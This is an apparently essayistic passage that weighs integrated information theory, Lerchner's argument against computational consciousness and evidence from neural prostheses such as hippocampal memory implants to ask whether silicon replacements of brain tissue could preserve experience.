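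On this account, to exist physically is to be affected by things and to have effects. A system has intrinsic cause-effect power if it affects itself, so that its present state limits what its previous state could have been and what its next state can be. A row of light sensors that all send signals to a screen affects the screen, but the sensors don't affect one another.

Because an experience is a whole, this power must also belong to the system as a whole. To measure this, one imagines dividing the system into parts in the way that least reduces its power over itself. The amount lost is called φ, or integrated information. If some division causes no loss, φ is zero and the system is really several systems. Among overlapping sets of elements, only the one with the highest φ counts as a complex, and the theory says that only complexes have experiences.

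A second quantity, capital Φ, is the sum of the φ values of all the causes, effects and relations within a complex. It is meant to measure how much experience there is, while the pattern that these causes, effects and relations form is meant to be the experience itself. Both φ and Φ are measured in ibits, short for intrinsic bits.

### Counting coins

The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three circuits that could each control a tollbooth whose gate opens after eight coins. Each circuit has three units that can be on or off, and each coin moves it to the next state in a cycle through all eight possible states. The three circuits give the same output for the same input, but their units affect one another differently. In the state used for the comparison, the first and second circuits are complexes with Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64 ibits. The third has a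 φ of zero as a whole and divides into three very small complexes.

Two counters small enough to work through by hand show how this is possible. Each has three units, A, B and C, whose states are written in that order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

| Coins so far | Counter 1 | Counter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
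| 6 | 011 | 011 |
| 7 | 111 | 001 |
| 8 (gate opens) | 000 | 000 |

In Counter 1, every coin flips A. It also flips B if A was on, and C if A and B were both on. B and C never affect A. Cutting every line from B and C back to A would therefore change nothing, so φ is zero.

In Counter 2, B copies the state A was in before the coin, and C copies the state B was in. A is on after the states 000, 010, 101 and 110 and off after the others, so it depends on all three units. However the units are divided into two groups, each group affects the other, as integration requires.

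*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* reports the objection that scientists could hardly justify claiming a difference in experience between systems that behave identically. The coin counters are compatible with Chalmers's functionalism, however, because their units follow different rules, so they aren't functional isomorphs. They challenge only the view that producing the same outputs is enough for the same experience.

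### A computer that imitates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply integrated information theory to a basic stored-program computer simulating a small network of on/off units. Such a computer keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out in turn. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, report that in one such case the original four-unit network has integrated information (Φ) of 391.25 ibits. The computer needs 117 units to produce the same stream of outputs, and its Φ is below 6 ibits.

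Findlay and colleagues conclude that two functionally equivalent systems can differ in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. They add that, according to the theory, a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experiences.

These are consequences of the theory, so they aren't evidence that the computer lacks experience. It is also unclear how far they conflict with functionalism. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the network and the computer give the same output but have different algorithmic structures. A computational functionalist who thinks experience depends on how a system computes its output could therefore agree that the two might differ in experience.

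The two sides disagree about simulations that do reproduce each step. If the computer kept a number for each of the four units and updated it by the right rule, Chalmers would say the computer had the network's organization. Defenders of integrated information theory reply that the numbers don't act on one another. A shared processor reads them and writes new ones, and only the physical parts that do this count under the theory.

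In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch say they suspect that a computer large enough to simulate a brain would break down into many tiny complexes, because each part of a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others.

How seriously to take this conjecture depends on how believable the theory's other implications are. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the theory implies a simple circuit for decoding error-correcting codes would, if built large enough, be vastly more conscious than a human. Tononi answered with a fourteen-page rebuttal, alternatively titled "the conscious grid". Anyone who can't believe that a decoder could be conscious has less reason to trust the theory's conclusion that a computer couldn't be.

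### What the theory implies for a replaced part of the brain

Suppose surgeons replace a piece of cortex in a patient's main complex with electronic neurons whose physical connections, including feedback connections, match the old ones. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. By the same reasoning, the new part should join the patient's complex, and her experience should stay the same.

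The match has to be close, because feedback alone doesn't ensure a high Φ. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before, form a complex with a Φ of only 7.65 ibits, while six units with denser and more varied connections can reach 11,452. Scale also matters, because an electronic neuron contains many transistors and the theory applies at whichever level of description gives the most integration. If the transistors inside a chip were more integrated with one another than the chip was with the rest of the brain, the chip might be left out of the patient's complex even though it performed the neuron's function perfectly.

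Suppose the surgeons instead connect the surrounding tissue to one general-purpose processor, which runs an accurate model of the missing piece. Every signal it sends back is correct, so the patient behaves as before. But the modelled neurons have no direct effect on one another, because the same few circuits compute what each one does. If Tononi and Koch's conjecture is right, the processor forms only tiny complexes, and no part of it belongs to the patient's own complex. She would then lose whatever experience the removed tissue supported but go on talking as if she still had it, like Joe in the fading qualia argument.

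This result holds even if the processor and her brain constantly exchange signals. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives the example of a six-unit network with a φ of 0.15 ibits, in which four of the units on their own have a φ of 0.27 ibits. Those four form the complex and the other two are not part of it, even though all six look like a single system to an outside observer.

The patient might also lose more than the removed cells contributed. In another example, a system of five units has a Φ of 22.26 ibits when the fifth unit is on and somewhat less when it is off. If the fifth unit is stuck off, the complex shrinks to the other four units and Φ drops to 3.35 ibits, although every unit is in the same state as when the fifth was off but able to turn on. On this theory, a silent neuron contributes to experience because it could have fired, and its neighbours contribute less when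 it no longer can.

The result would be different if the surgeons replaced the cerebellum. It has several times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but they are organized in separate modules and, according to the theory, lie outside the complex that supports our experience. A perfect artificial cerebellum should therefore leave a patient's experience unchanged, even if it ran on an ordinary laptop. We could not infer from its success how a processor in the cortex would affect experience.

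### Twin Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2015) tests the theory by imagining that this kind of replacement happens to Tononi himself. Tiny robots enter his brain without his knowledge and take over from his neurons. If each robot simply did one neuron's job, the physical feedback would survive, and Shanahan recognizes that the replacement might then be compatible with the theory. So his robots only relay signals to an external computer, which simulates the neurons and also the connections between those it has already taken over, until all the feedback is in the software.

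The resulting Twin Tononi behaves exactly like the original. He insists that he is conscious and that no digital simulation could be. Then he sees a scan of his head in which his neurons are inactive. He can refuse to believe the scan, stop claiming to be conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, because the scan is accurate and Tononi and Koch regard their own consciousness as the one thing they are absolutely certain of. The original Tononi would have to say that the twin is wrong and has no experience.

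Shanahan then makes the replacement reversible. While the simulation is in control, someone tortures the twin. Afterwards the biological neurons take over again, with their connections updated to reflect what happened. Tononi now remembers terrible pain, although his theory implies that nobody felt any. Shanahan offers him 10,000 dollars to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before his neurons take over. If Tononi's theory is right, he would get the money without anyone suffering, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept.

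He is probably right about that, but a refusal would only show that Tononi wasn't certain of his theory. Someone who thought the theory 95 per cent likely would still be foolish to accept a 5 per cent chance of real torture for that price.

Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. If Tononi knows that he is conscious, his consciousness ought to have something to do with his saying so. On his theory, this means his brain's high Φ should play a part, but he has never measured it. Shanahan describes a machine that could calculate the Φ of any system, including itself. A version built from neurons would find a high value and correctly report that it was conscious, while a digital copy would find a low value and correctly report that it was not. Our brains don't work like this, because Tononi says that he is conscious without measuring his Φ, and so does his twin.

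A defender of the theory can reply that the feedback connections in Tononi's brain, which give it a high Φ, also help to produce his words. The twin's words have different physical causes, so Shanahan assumes too much when he calls the two chains of cause and effect "isomorphic". This reply seems correct, but it doesn't explain how Tononi could tell which of the two he is. Shanahan doesn't conclude that functionalism is true. He would keep integrated information as a measure scientists can use on brains, but drop the claim that it is identical to consciousness.

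### Computation as a description

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner also denies that a program could be conscious, but he claims that understanding what computation is, without a theory of consciousness, is enough to see why. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but doesn't speak for the company (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

On the standard definition, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping *f* matches its physical states to the computation's abstract states and keeps them in step. Suppose that physical state *p* leads to *p*′ by the laws of physics, and abstract state *A* leads to *A*′ by the rules of the program. The system carries out that step if

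*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′.

In a calculator, for instance, *f* might match one pattern of voltages to "2 + 3" and the next pattern to "5".

Lerchner asks where *f* comes from. Voltages vary continuously. A transistor may settle at a stable level by itself, but somebody has to decide that a whole range of voltages counts as the same symbol, "1". A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts physically changes the circuit but leaves the symbol, and so the computation, unchanged. Lerchner thinks only a living agent with experiences, which he calls the mapmaker, can make this decision. The mapmaker forms concepts from its experiences and then assigns symbols to them. He concludes that computation presupposes a conscious being, so it can't be what makes a being conscious.

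Lerchner distinguishes simulation from instantiation on this basis. Simulating a process means manipulating symbols so that they track it, while instantiating it means reproducing the physical process itself. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without producing any glucose. In his view, an artificial system might be conscious if it instantiated the right physical processes, but it would be conscious because of its physical make-up, not because of any program.

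### Whether computation needs an interpreter

*Computation enables action*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the idea that machine consciousness is impossible "absurd", on the grounds that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner can agree that brains aren't magical, because he allows that an artificial system could be conscious. A stronger objection to his view would be that things can compute without anyone to interpret them.

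The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has an account of this sort. He thinks a system computes when it manipulates "digits", which are physical states that the system's own organization distinguishes. If a tollbooth's circuit responds the same way to 4.9 and 5.1 volts, the gate opens in either case, whether or not anyone has decided that both count as "1".

Lerchner replies that an outsider still chooses how to group the states. He imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The same steps could represent a melody, the melody played backwards or a stream of stock prices. If someone grouped the voltages differently, the steps could also be noise.

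Most of these interpretations change what the steps stand for but not their pattern. Functionalists think experience depends on the pattern, so it doesn't matter to them whether an outsider hears it as music or reads it as prices. They also care about what the device would have done with other inputs, and a device that can only run through one series has very little organization of that kind. The interpretation as noise is a better objection because it changes the grain. Functionalists have to say which grain matters, and Chalmers's answer, one fine enough to determine behaviour, may not satisfy everyone. But Lerchner would have to show that only a conscious agent could settle the question, and he hasn't.

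Lerchner's second argument is that a logic gate switches because the voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, and would do the same if its symbols meant nothing. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner replies that pain in a living brain is physically made of the brain's processes, so the pain has effects when they do. A functionalist could say the same about a chip. To refute the functionalist, Lerchner would have to know which physical processes pain can be made of, and that requires the theory of consciousness he hoped to do without.

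*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) proposes "physical identity" as the test of whether something instantiates a process. But no two neurons are physically identical in every respect, so the test can't distinguish a good replacement from a bad one until someone specifies which respects matter.

### Mechanical hearts and silicon neurons

Lerchner applies his distinction to the gradual replacement of neurons by comparing a neuron to a heart. A mechanical heart pumps blood, but a real one also releases hormones and exchanges signals with the nervous system, and patients with mechanical hearts often have subtle health problems as a result. He says that a chip that copies only a neuron's electrical firing similarly leaves out its metabolism and chemistry. He concludes that there is no mystery in the patient losing qualia, because the surgeons have removed what the qualia depended on.

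Lerchner's comparison with a mechanical heart supports a different conclusion from the one he wants. A mechanical heart causes problems that doctors can detect, so it doesn't do everything the organ did. This is Cao's objection to silicon neurons, and it doesn't depend on what computation is. A mechanical heart also pumps blood rather than simulating pumping. Likewise, a chip between two living neurons makes the second one fire, so it can't be what Lerchner calls a "causally inert" simulation. Chalmers's chips also release chemical signals. Lerchner doesn't explain what happens halfway through the operations either, when the surgeons have removed only some of what experience depends on.

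### The transduction fallacy, in a robot and in a patient

Lerchner argues that giving a computer a body would not give it experience. Many people think a body would make the computer's symbols meaningful, and he agrees that sensors can link symbols to the things they refer to. In a robot, sensors turn heat or pressure into voltages, and a converter turns those into numbers. The program only calculates new numbers from these, and motors turn the results into movement. Lerchner points out that a weather model does not become the weather when it is connected to live instruments. He uses the term "transduction fallacy" for the belief that a program's calculations become experience because it is connected to sensors and motors.

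He adds that anyone who thinks a robot's program produces experience must suppose that its chip could be conscious because of its material alone, whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow, because a chip goes through different physical events when it runs a different program, and a functionalist can say that only some of those events amount to experience.

A device at the edge of a patient's nervous system, such as a cochlear implant, is an easier case for Lerchner than a robot. The patient is already conscious, so he can say that the experience occurs in her living tissue and that the implant merely sends it signals. A device in the middle of her brain is a harder case for him. Engineers choose what the numbers inside it stand for, but the neurons next to it respond to its current, whatever anyone takes it to mean. If the device responds identically to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, the difference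 never reaches those neurons. So the way the device groups its voltages affects a conscious brain without anyone interpreting it.

Lerchner could accept this and say that what matters is the device's physical make-up. He would then have to say how much of a patient surgeons could replace. He defines the mapmaker as the entire living organism, not as some part of the brain. Thesea, whose surgeons replace her whole nervous system, might still have a liver and lungs and would starve without food. If that makes her a mapmaker, it seems that a conscious being can think with silicon. If it doesn't, the metabolism of neurons in particular must matter, and the argument about computation gives no reason to think so. A robot doesn't raise this difficulty because it has no living body.

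### From dedicated circuits to an ordinary computer

In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Derek Shiller (2026) uses the term "enbrained" to distinguish a silicon brain from a brain simulation. A system is enbrained to the degree that particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of its algorithm. Each piece has to keep the same role over time, avoid taking on many very different roles, and work for that system alone. A chip designed for mining Bitcoin meets these conditions well because it has circuits for each part of one calculation. Shiller argues that human brains also meet them fairly well, since the visual cortex processes vision for years, although many regions seem to have several functions. A program on an ordinary computer does not meet them well, because the processor carries out one part of the program after another and may serve other programs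 in between.

Shiller thinks that requiring enbrainment for consciousness may help answer the objection that, with a clever enough mapping, almost any object carries out almost any computation. If it does, even people who think the mind is a computation would have a reason to care about the hardware. He doesn't claim to have shown that consciousness requires enbrainment.

A medical implant isn't necessarily enbrained, since it can belong to a single patient and still do all its calculations on one processor. The retinal implant PRIMA comes closer, because each of its pixels handles the light from one small part of the scene. Suppose engineers one day build dedicated circuits like this for the visual cortex, and patients who receive them see exactly as they did before. A computational functionalist would expect this because the circuits carry out the right computation, and a defender of integrated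 information theory would expect it because they have the right physical connections. Chandaria and colleagues explain that systems with the same intrinsic causal structure always carry out the same computation, but systems with different causal structures can also carry out the same computation. A mind moved to an ordinary computer would keep at most the computation, so the success of the dedicated circuits gives no reason to think it would keep its experiences.

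Engineers might try to close this gap with an implant that ran its model on a general-purpose processor. But integrated information theory predicts that the patient would say nothing had changed even if she had lost part of her experience. The processor would also send real currents into a living brain, which might still produce all the experience she still had. A simulation of her whole brain would leave no living tissue to receive those currents.

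## What existing devices have replaced, and how much experience depended on it

No surgeon has yet given anyone an artificial visual cortex, whether made of dedicated circuits or run on a processor. Engineers have so far mostly replaced tissue that people can lose and still be conscious. This weakens the argument from prostheses, because if a patient was conscious with neither the tissue nor the device, we would expect her to stay conscious after receiving the device, whether or not silicon can have experiences.

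### Ears, eyes and speech

People who need a cochlear implant have usually lost the sound-sensing cells of the inner ear. They can't hear, but they still see, think and feel pain. Recipients of the PRIMA retinal implant had lost the centre of their vision but were otherwise as conscious as anyone else. In both cases, one kind of experience is lost when the tissue dies and partly returns with the device. Turning a lamp off and on in a dark room also removes and restores sight, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the device does more than supply a signal.

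The living brain also has to learn to use that signal. The writer Michael Chorost, who has a cochlear implant, compared experiences with Terry Byland, who had an early retinal implant with sixteen electrodes. Byland's field of vision was about nine inches wide and had no depth, so he scanned back and forth. He had learned that a certain pattern of dark and light meant the edge between his driveway and the sidewalk, although it didn't look like an edge in the way a sighted person would expect. Chorost had learned to hear in much the same way, by matching unfamiliar inputs to what he already knew.

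Speech interfaces replace even less of the brain, and the paralysed people who use them were conscious before the interfaces let them communicate. Some experimental implants stimulate the visual cortex, and blind people who have them see spots of light. But these implants excite living cortical cells, so they supply the visual cortex with input and do not replace it.

### How the hippocampal prosthesis works

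The hippocampal memory prosthesis is a better test because it is meant to replace a connection inside the brain. According to USC ITEMS's *Hippocampal Prosthesis*, it records spikes in the CA3 region and uses them to predict the pattern it should produce in the CA1 region.

The prediction comes from a multi-input, multi-output model, or MIMO model. For each CA1 neuron, it calculates a number *w*, which represents how close the neuron is to firing:

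*w* = *u*(*k*, *x*) + *a*(*h*, *y*) + noise.

The model predicts a spike whenever *w* reaches a threshold. *x* represents the recent spikes of the recorded CA3 neurons, and *k* describes how much those spikes raise or lower *w* and for how long. *y* represents the modeled neuron's own recent spikes, and *h* describes their after-effects, since a neuron that has just fired is usually harder to fire again. The noise term covers influences that the electrodes don't record.

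Suppose that a CA1 neuron receives signals from two CA3 neurons, A and B, and that its threshold is 1. A recent spike from A adds 0.5 and one from B adds 0.3. If both have fired, they add a further 0.4 between them, which makes the model nonlinear. If the CA1 neuron has just fired, that subtracts 0.6. With these invented figures and a noise of −0.1, the model gives:

- A fires alone: *w* = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so there is no spike.
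- A and B both fire: *w* = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.1, so there is a spike.
- A and B both fire just after the CA1 neuron has fired: *w* = 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5, so there is no spike.

Engineers estimate *k* and *h* by recording from both regions while an animal or a person does a memory task. According to PBS's *Inside the Memory Machine*, the early predictions for rats were right about 90 per cent of the time. The review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* (2026) reports that the model also predicted CA1 spikes accurately in eight people with epilepsy. The engineers have also put the model on a dedicated chip, according to USC BMSR, the university's centre for biomedical simulation.

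With this method, engineers can fit the model only to a circuit that still works, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace missing tissue. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* that a patient's memory may fail before anyone has recorded normal activity. They add that researchers have transferred patterns from one subject to another, but only in a limited way.

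### Rats with a weakened hippocampus

In the rat experiments, a rat pressed one of two levers, went to the other side of the cage and poked its nose into an opening, then had to come back and press the other lever. Sam Deadwyler and Robert Hampson of Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center noticed that when the pattern in CA3 was weak at the first press, the rat often chose the wrong lever later. They and Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California tried supplying the CA1 pattern that went with a correct choice.

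PBS reports that trained rats chose correctly 80 per cent of the time without the device and 95 per cent with it. When the researchers supplied the wrong pattern, the rats chose correctly 75 per cent of the time. Rats new to the task improved from about 60 per cent to just under 80. The wrong-pattern control shows that the rats' choices depended on which pattern the device produced, and that electrical stimulation alone didn't help.

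These figures are for healthy rats, so they measure enhancement. A faithful replacement for the connection should not have produced them. When the signal from CA3 was weak, the rat's own circuit passed on the mistake, and an exact substitute would have done the same. The device helped by supplying a better output than the circuit normally produced.

*A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (Berger, Hampson and colleagues, 2011) came closer to testing replacement, because the device restored rats' performance after a drug had blocked signalling in their hippocampus. The device did some of the work the tissue had stopped doing, and the rest of the brain could use the result.

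But the work was very limited. The rat had to remember which of two levers it had pressed, so the device had to convey only one binary choice to CA1. The memory had to last only seconds, so some press accounts exaggerated when they described "lasting memories". The drug also suppressed the neurons without removing them. The CA1 cells were still there to receive the stimulation, and everything that used their activity was living tissue.

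The same team then tested monkeys. A monkey saw an image with a circle or a square around it, followed by a screen with five images. After a circle, it had to choose the same image, and after a square, it had to choose the image in the bottom left corner. The device again led to more correct choices. Medical Xpress' *Neural codes for memory implants* (2013) describes another test, in which a similar device in the prefrontal cortex brought the performance of monkeys intoxicated with cocaine back to normal. Here too, the device restored function, but the tissue was only temporarily impaired.

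Discover's *augmenting memory with a neuroprosthesis* raises the possibility that the device does so well only because the tasks are artificial and repetitive. This worry seems reasonable, because if a few patterns recur hundreds of times, a model can learn to tell them apart while doing far less than the hippocampus does for an animal in the wild.

### Trials in people

The human volunteers were people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) first recorded from CA3 and CA1 while the patients did a memory task, and fitted the model to each person's recordings. In a later session, they stimulated CA1 with the pattern the model predicted while the patient looked at a picture to remember.

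Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) gives results for eight patients. Stimulation improved their performance by 37 per cent when they had to pick out a simple image from four or five after a short delay, and by 35 per cent when they had to recognise distinctive photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes before. These percentages are relative to each baseline, so a patient who went from 60 correct answers in a hundred to 81 would have improved by 35 per cent.

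As controls, the patients received no stimulation on some trials and random pulses on others. The random pulses left their performance about the same or made it worse. In *Improvement in Delayed Recognition Using a Novel Neural Prosthesis*, Wicks, Witcher and colleagues had found the same advantage for the model's patterns over both controls in three patients. These results are decent evidence that the pattern of stimulation mattered in people too.

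The patients' own CA3 neurons went on sending signals to CA1 while the device added pulses, so none of this tested replacement. Hampson described the stimulation "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it". He had earlier told PBS both that the device substitutes for the hippocampus's processing and that it simply strengthens the processing already there, but only the second description fits the human trials.

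In their 2022 study, Roeder and colleagues tested stimulation on 24 people from the same pool of patients. Some received patterns that the MIMO model predicted live. Others received fixed patterns that the researchers had worked out beforehand for categories of picture, such as animals or tools, and a few received both. The control was either a random pattern or the pattern for a different category. The table gives the average share of pictures that patients later recognised.

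| Patients | Model's pattern | No stimulation | Random or wrong-category pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired memory (12) | 75.5% | 61.9% | 56.4% |
| Normal memory (12) | 83.0% | 76.1% | 75.9% |

The people with impaired memory gained more, but no one in the study had more than moderate impairment, so all of them had a hippocampus that could still do much of its job. The researchers also left out pictures of buildings, because stimulation had consistently made memory for those worse. They had reason to suspect that this category was badly designed, since it included bridges and architectural features as well as houses, but leaving it out made the results look better.

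In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) included buildings among the five categories they tested. They gave 14 patients a fixed stimulation pattern for each category and compared performance separately for every patient and category. Stimulation with the matching pattern significantly improved memory in nine of the 67 possible comparisons and worsened it in five. Stimulation with the wrong category's pattern improved memory in seven and worsened it in nine.

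That is weak evidence that each pattern carried specific content. The wrong patterns changed memory about as often as the right ones, but improved it less often. Each comparison also had so few trials that it would have detected a real effect only about one time in ten. The clearest sign of a benefit came from the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved on at least one category.

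Roeder and colleagues leave open whether their stimulation writes a memory code or reinforces an existing one, and the answer affects what the device could be said to replace. Deadwyler told PBS that the CA3 and CA1 patterns indicate that the brain is storing or recalling a memory, but not what the memory is. If he is right, the device may do little more than prompt the hippocampus to store whatever it is already processing. USC ITEMS makes the stronger claim that the model reproduces the detailed coding that allows memories of particular items to form. The results with wrong-category patterns fit Deadwyler's description at least as well as they fit this claim.

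Another reason not to infer much about experience from these trials is that the researchers stimulated the patients only when they first saw a picture. The device delivered no stimulation during the recognition test, 15 minutes or more later. So when a patient felt sure that she had seen a photograph before, her brain was producing that feeling while the stimulator was inactive, though the earlier stimulation may have helped cause it.

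Newer work has not yet filled the gap. In their 2026 review, He and colleagues describe memory prostheses as still largely exploratory.

### The same output by different means

At a conference, Chorost asked Berger whether having a mathematical model of the hippocampus's output meant that he understood the hippocampus. Berger said it depended on what one meant by "understand". He explained that a silicon version of the real circuitry, with its billions of synapses, would take far too long to run, and that it was much more efficient to find equations that produced the same output by different means. He added that the model's pattern of activity didn't match that of the physical hippocampus.

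The model relates incoming spikes to outgoing spikes and leaves out most of what happens in between. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the device isn't an attempt at the kind of replacement in Chalmers's thought experiments. The device also covers very little of the region. In the 2024 trial, the stimulator could use at most 16 channels per patient, while a human CA1 contains millions of neurons.

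Even if such a device worked perfectly, a defender of organizational invariance would have no reason to expect it to contribute to experience what the original region did, because its fine-grained organization would be different. A failure would not count against the principle either.

Van der Weij and Erden (2025), in *Memory, identity, and technology*, say that the developers of such prostheses assume a form of functionalism in which technology that is functionally equivalent to part of the brain can take over its work without harming the person's mental states. They think this view is too uncertain to accept uncritically, and argue that material differences in function could change what it is like to have a mental state, including a memory.

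Van der Weij and Erden are right that somebody who expects a patient's inner life to stay the same is relying on a philosophical view. But the developers can justify the device without expecting this. If a patient with a failing memory can recognise her grandchildren again, the device has done what they wanted, even if remembering feels different. Functionalists also have reason to think it might feel different, because a device that reproduces only some of the hippocampus's output isn't functionally equivalent to the hippocampus.

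The neuroscientist Loren Frank told PBS that when you remember your breakfast, you may recall how it tasted, where you were and what somebody said, all of which the brain processes and stores in various parts of the neocortex. It isn't clear that a hippocampal device could bring back all of this. Frank also points out that a memory has to feel different from the present. A shopper who remembers parking her car should not feel as if she is parking it. Recognition tests with pictures don't measure how much of an experience a person recalls or whether the memory feels different from the present.

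### A chip in place of the cerebellum

Hogri, Bamford and colleagues replaced a different circuit in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis for the substitution of a cerebellar learning function in anesthetized rats* (2015). If an animal repeatedly hears a sound just before a puff of air hits its eye, it learns to blink at the sound. This learning depends on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate and time movements.

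The researchers built a chip that changed its own connections according to rules modelled on those of the cerebellum. Electrodes picked up signals about the sound and the air puff from the areas that normally send input to the cerebellum, and the chip's output triggered the blink. After enough pairings of sound and puff, the chip triggered a blink in response to the sound.

The cerebellar chip goes further than the hippocampal work in one way, because it learned the association itself. The researchers didn't first have to record a healthy cerebellum performing the task and fit a model to it. The chip's design also resembles the original circuit more closely, because its learning rules came from the biology. It is a small example of a device taking over a computation between two parts of a living brain.

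However, the rats were under anaesthetic, so they presumably had no experience of the sound, the puff or the blink for the chip to preserve. The experiment shows that a chip can learn a reflex on behalf of a brain. It provides no evidence on whether a chip can take over part of a conscious process, and Hogri and colleagues did not set out to show that it could.

### People who live without the tissue

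Even if engineers perfected both of these central devices, we would already know that a person can be conscious without the parts they replace.

The best-known case of damage to the hippocampus is Henry Molaison. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of it from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. For the rest of his life he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, but he could hold a conversation, do crosswords and talk about his childhood. He once said that "every day is alone in itself", whatever joy or sorrow it had brought, which strongly suggests that he still had experiences. Some of his hippocampus survived the operation, but people who have lost more of theirs to a brain infection are also awake and responsive, and can say what they see and feel.

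Experience seems to depend even less on the cerebellum. Yu and colleagues (2015) described a 24-year-old woman in China who was born without one. She had been late to walk and talk, was unsteady on her feet, and had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea. The missing cerebellum affected her movement and speech, but there was no reason to doubt that she felt dizzy.

These cases show that somebody can lose the hippocampus and still see, hear, feel pain and know that something is wrong. So if a patient with a hippocampal implant is conscious, that is no evidence that the implant helps to make her conscious. The hippocampus may still affect what it is like to imagine something, and perhaps what it is like to remember. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007), Hassabis and colleagues asked people with hippocampal damage to imagine scenes such as lying on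 a beach. Most could describe only disconnected fragments, not a coherent place. A prosthesis that restored this ability would be more interesting than one that improved scores on a picture test.

### Why the successes are in these places

Engineers chose these parts of the nervous system for practical reasons, not because they matter little to consciousness. They started with the ear and the eye because surgeons can reach them and the signals there are fairly well understood. The hippocampal trials recruited people whose doctors had already put electrodes in that region to look for seizures. Participants also have to be conscious to volunteer, learn to use a device and say whether it works.

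Trials of neural prostheses tend to replace tissue that a person can be conscious without. A patient who needs a prosthesis has usually lost the tissue already, and if she is awake and able to consent to surgery, that tissue wasn't necessary for consciousness. We therefore can't conclude from a successful prosthesis that tissue that is necessary for consciousness could also be replaced.

Damage to small areas in the upper brainstem, or to both sides of the thalamus, can put a person in a coma. Damage to the visual cortex can destroy sight in someone whose eyes are healthy. No existing device takes over the input-output function of any of these areas. We would learn the most from replacing these areas, since a patient's experience would be missing before the operation and might come back afterwards.

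Functionalists can fairly reply that this gives no reason to think such a replacement would fail. The lack of devices for the thalamus reflects how hard they are to build. But the argument from existing prostheses was meant to give a reason to expect success in the rest of the brain, and we would have seen the same successes so far even if experience needed neurons.

Even a hippocampal implant may have few suitable patients. Chorost asked the scientist Jerry Loeb who has damage only to the hippocampus, and Loeb said it wasn't clear that such a group existed. Chorost still thinks that developing the implant would be a step towards replacing larger parts of the brain. That may be true of the engineering, since the same electrodes and models might be useful elsewhere, but the larger parts would still be just as important to experience.

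### From any part to every part

Suppose engineers eventually overcome this problem. They replace one part of the visual cortex in one patient, another part in a second, and so on, until they have replaced every part of the brain in somebody. It still would not follow that they could replace every part in the same person.

A circuit of three units shows why. Each unit is on or off, and in normal use all three keep one another on. An original unit, which we can call a neuron, will be on at the next step if either of the other two is on now, or if all three are off. Otherwise it will be off. A replacement chip follows the same rule, except that it stays off when all three units are off.

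Three units have eight possible combinations of on and off. A chip does exactly what a neuron would do in seven of them, but when all three are off, only a neuron starts up by itself.

Suppose a brief disturbance turns all three units off. The table shows what happens next, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The chips replace the first unit, then the second, then the third.

| Chips in the circuit | After the disturbance | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
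|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| One | 000 | 011 | 111 | 111 |
| Two | 000 | 001 | 110 | 111 |
| Three | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |

When a chip replaces any one of the three neurons, the circuit recovers from a disturbance almost as quickly as before. With two chips, the delay is still short. With three, the first disturbance stops the circuit permanently, because the chips can't start up by themselves. An engineer who tested one chip in each position in turn would miss this defect, because the remaining neurons would restart the chip every time, and could wrongly conclude that chips can do the job of neurons.

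A functionalist will correctly say that these chips were not equivalent to the neurons. If each chip follows the same rule as the neuron it replaces in all eight combinations, replacing every neuron can't change what the circuit does, because each step depends only on the current states and the rules, and both are the same as before. So the example is no objection to Chalmers, who stipulates that his chips match the neurons completely. If the copies are exact and the circuit's function survives the replacement of any single part, it also survives the replacement of all of them.

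Engineers have tested real devices only when surrounded by living tissue, so these tests can't show how a device would behave in conditions that arise only when the parts around it are devices too. Testing that would require connecting several replacements to one another and running them with no living tissue in between, which none of the trials described here did.

The devices would also have to take over the learning that Byland's brain did and the remembering that the epilepsy patients' brains did after the stimulator stopped.

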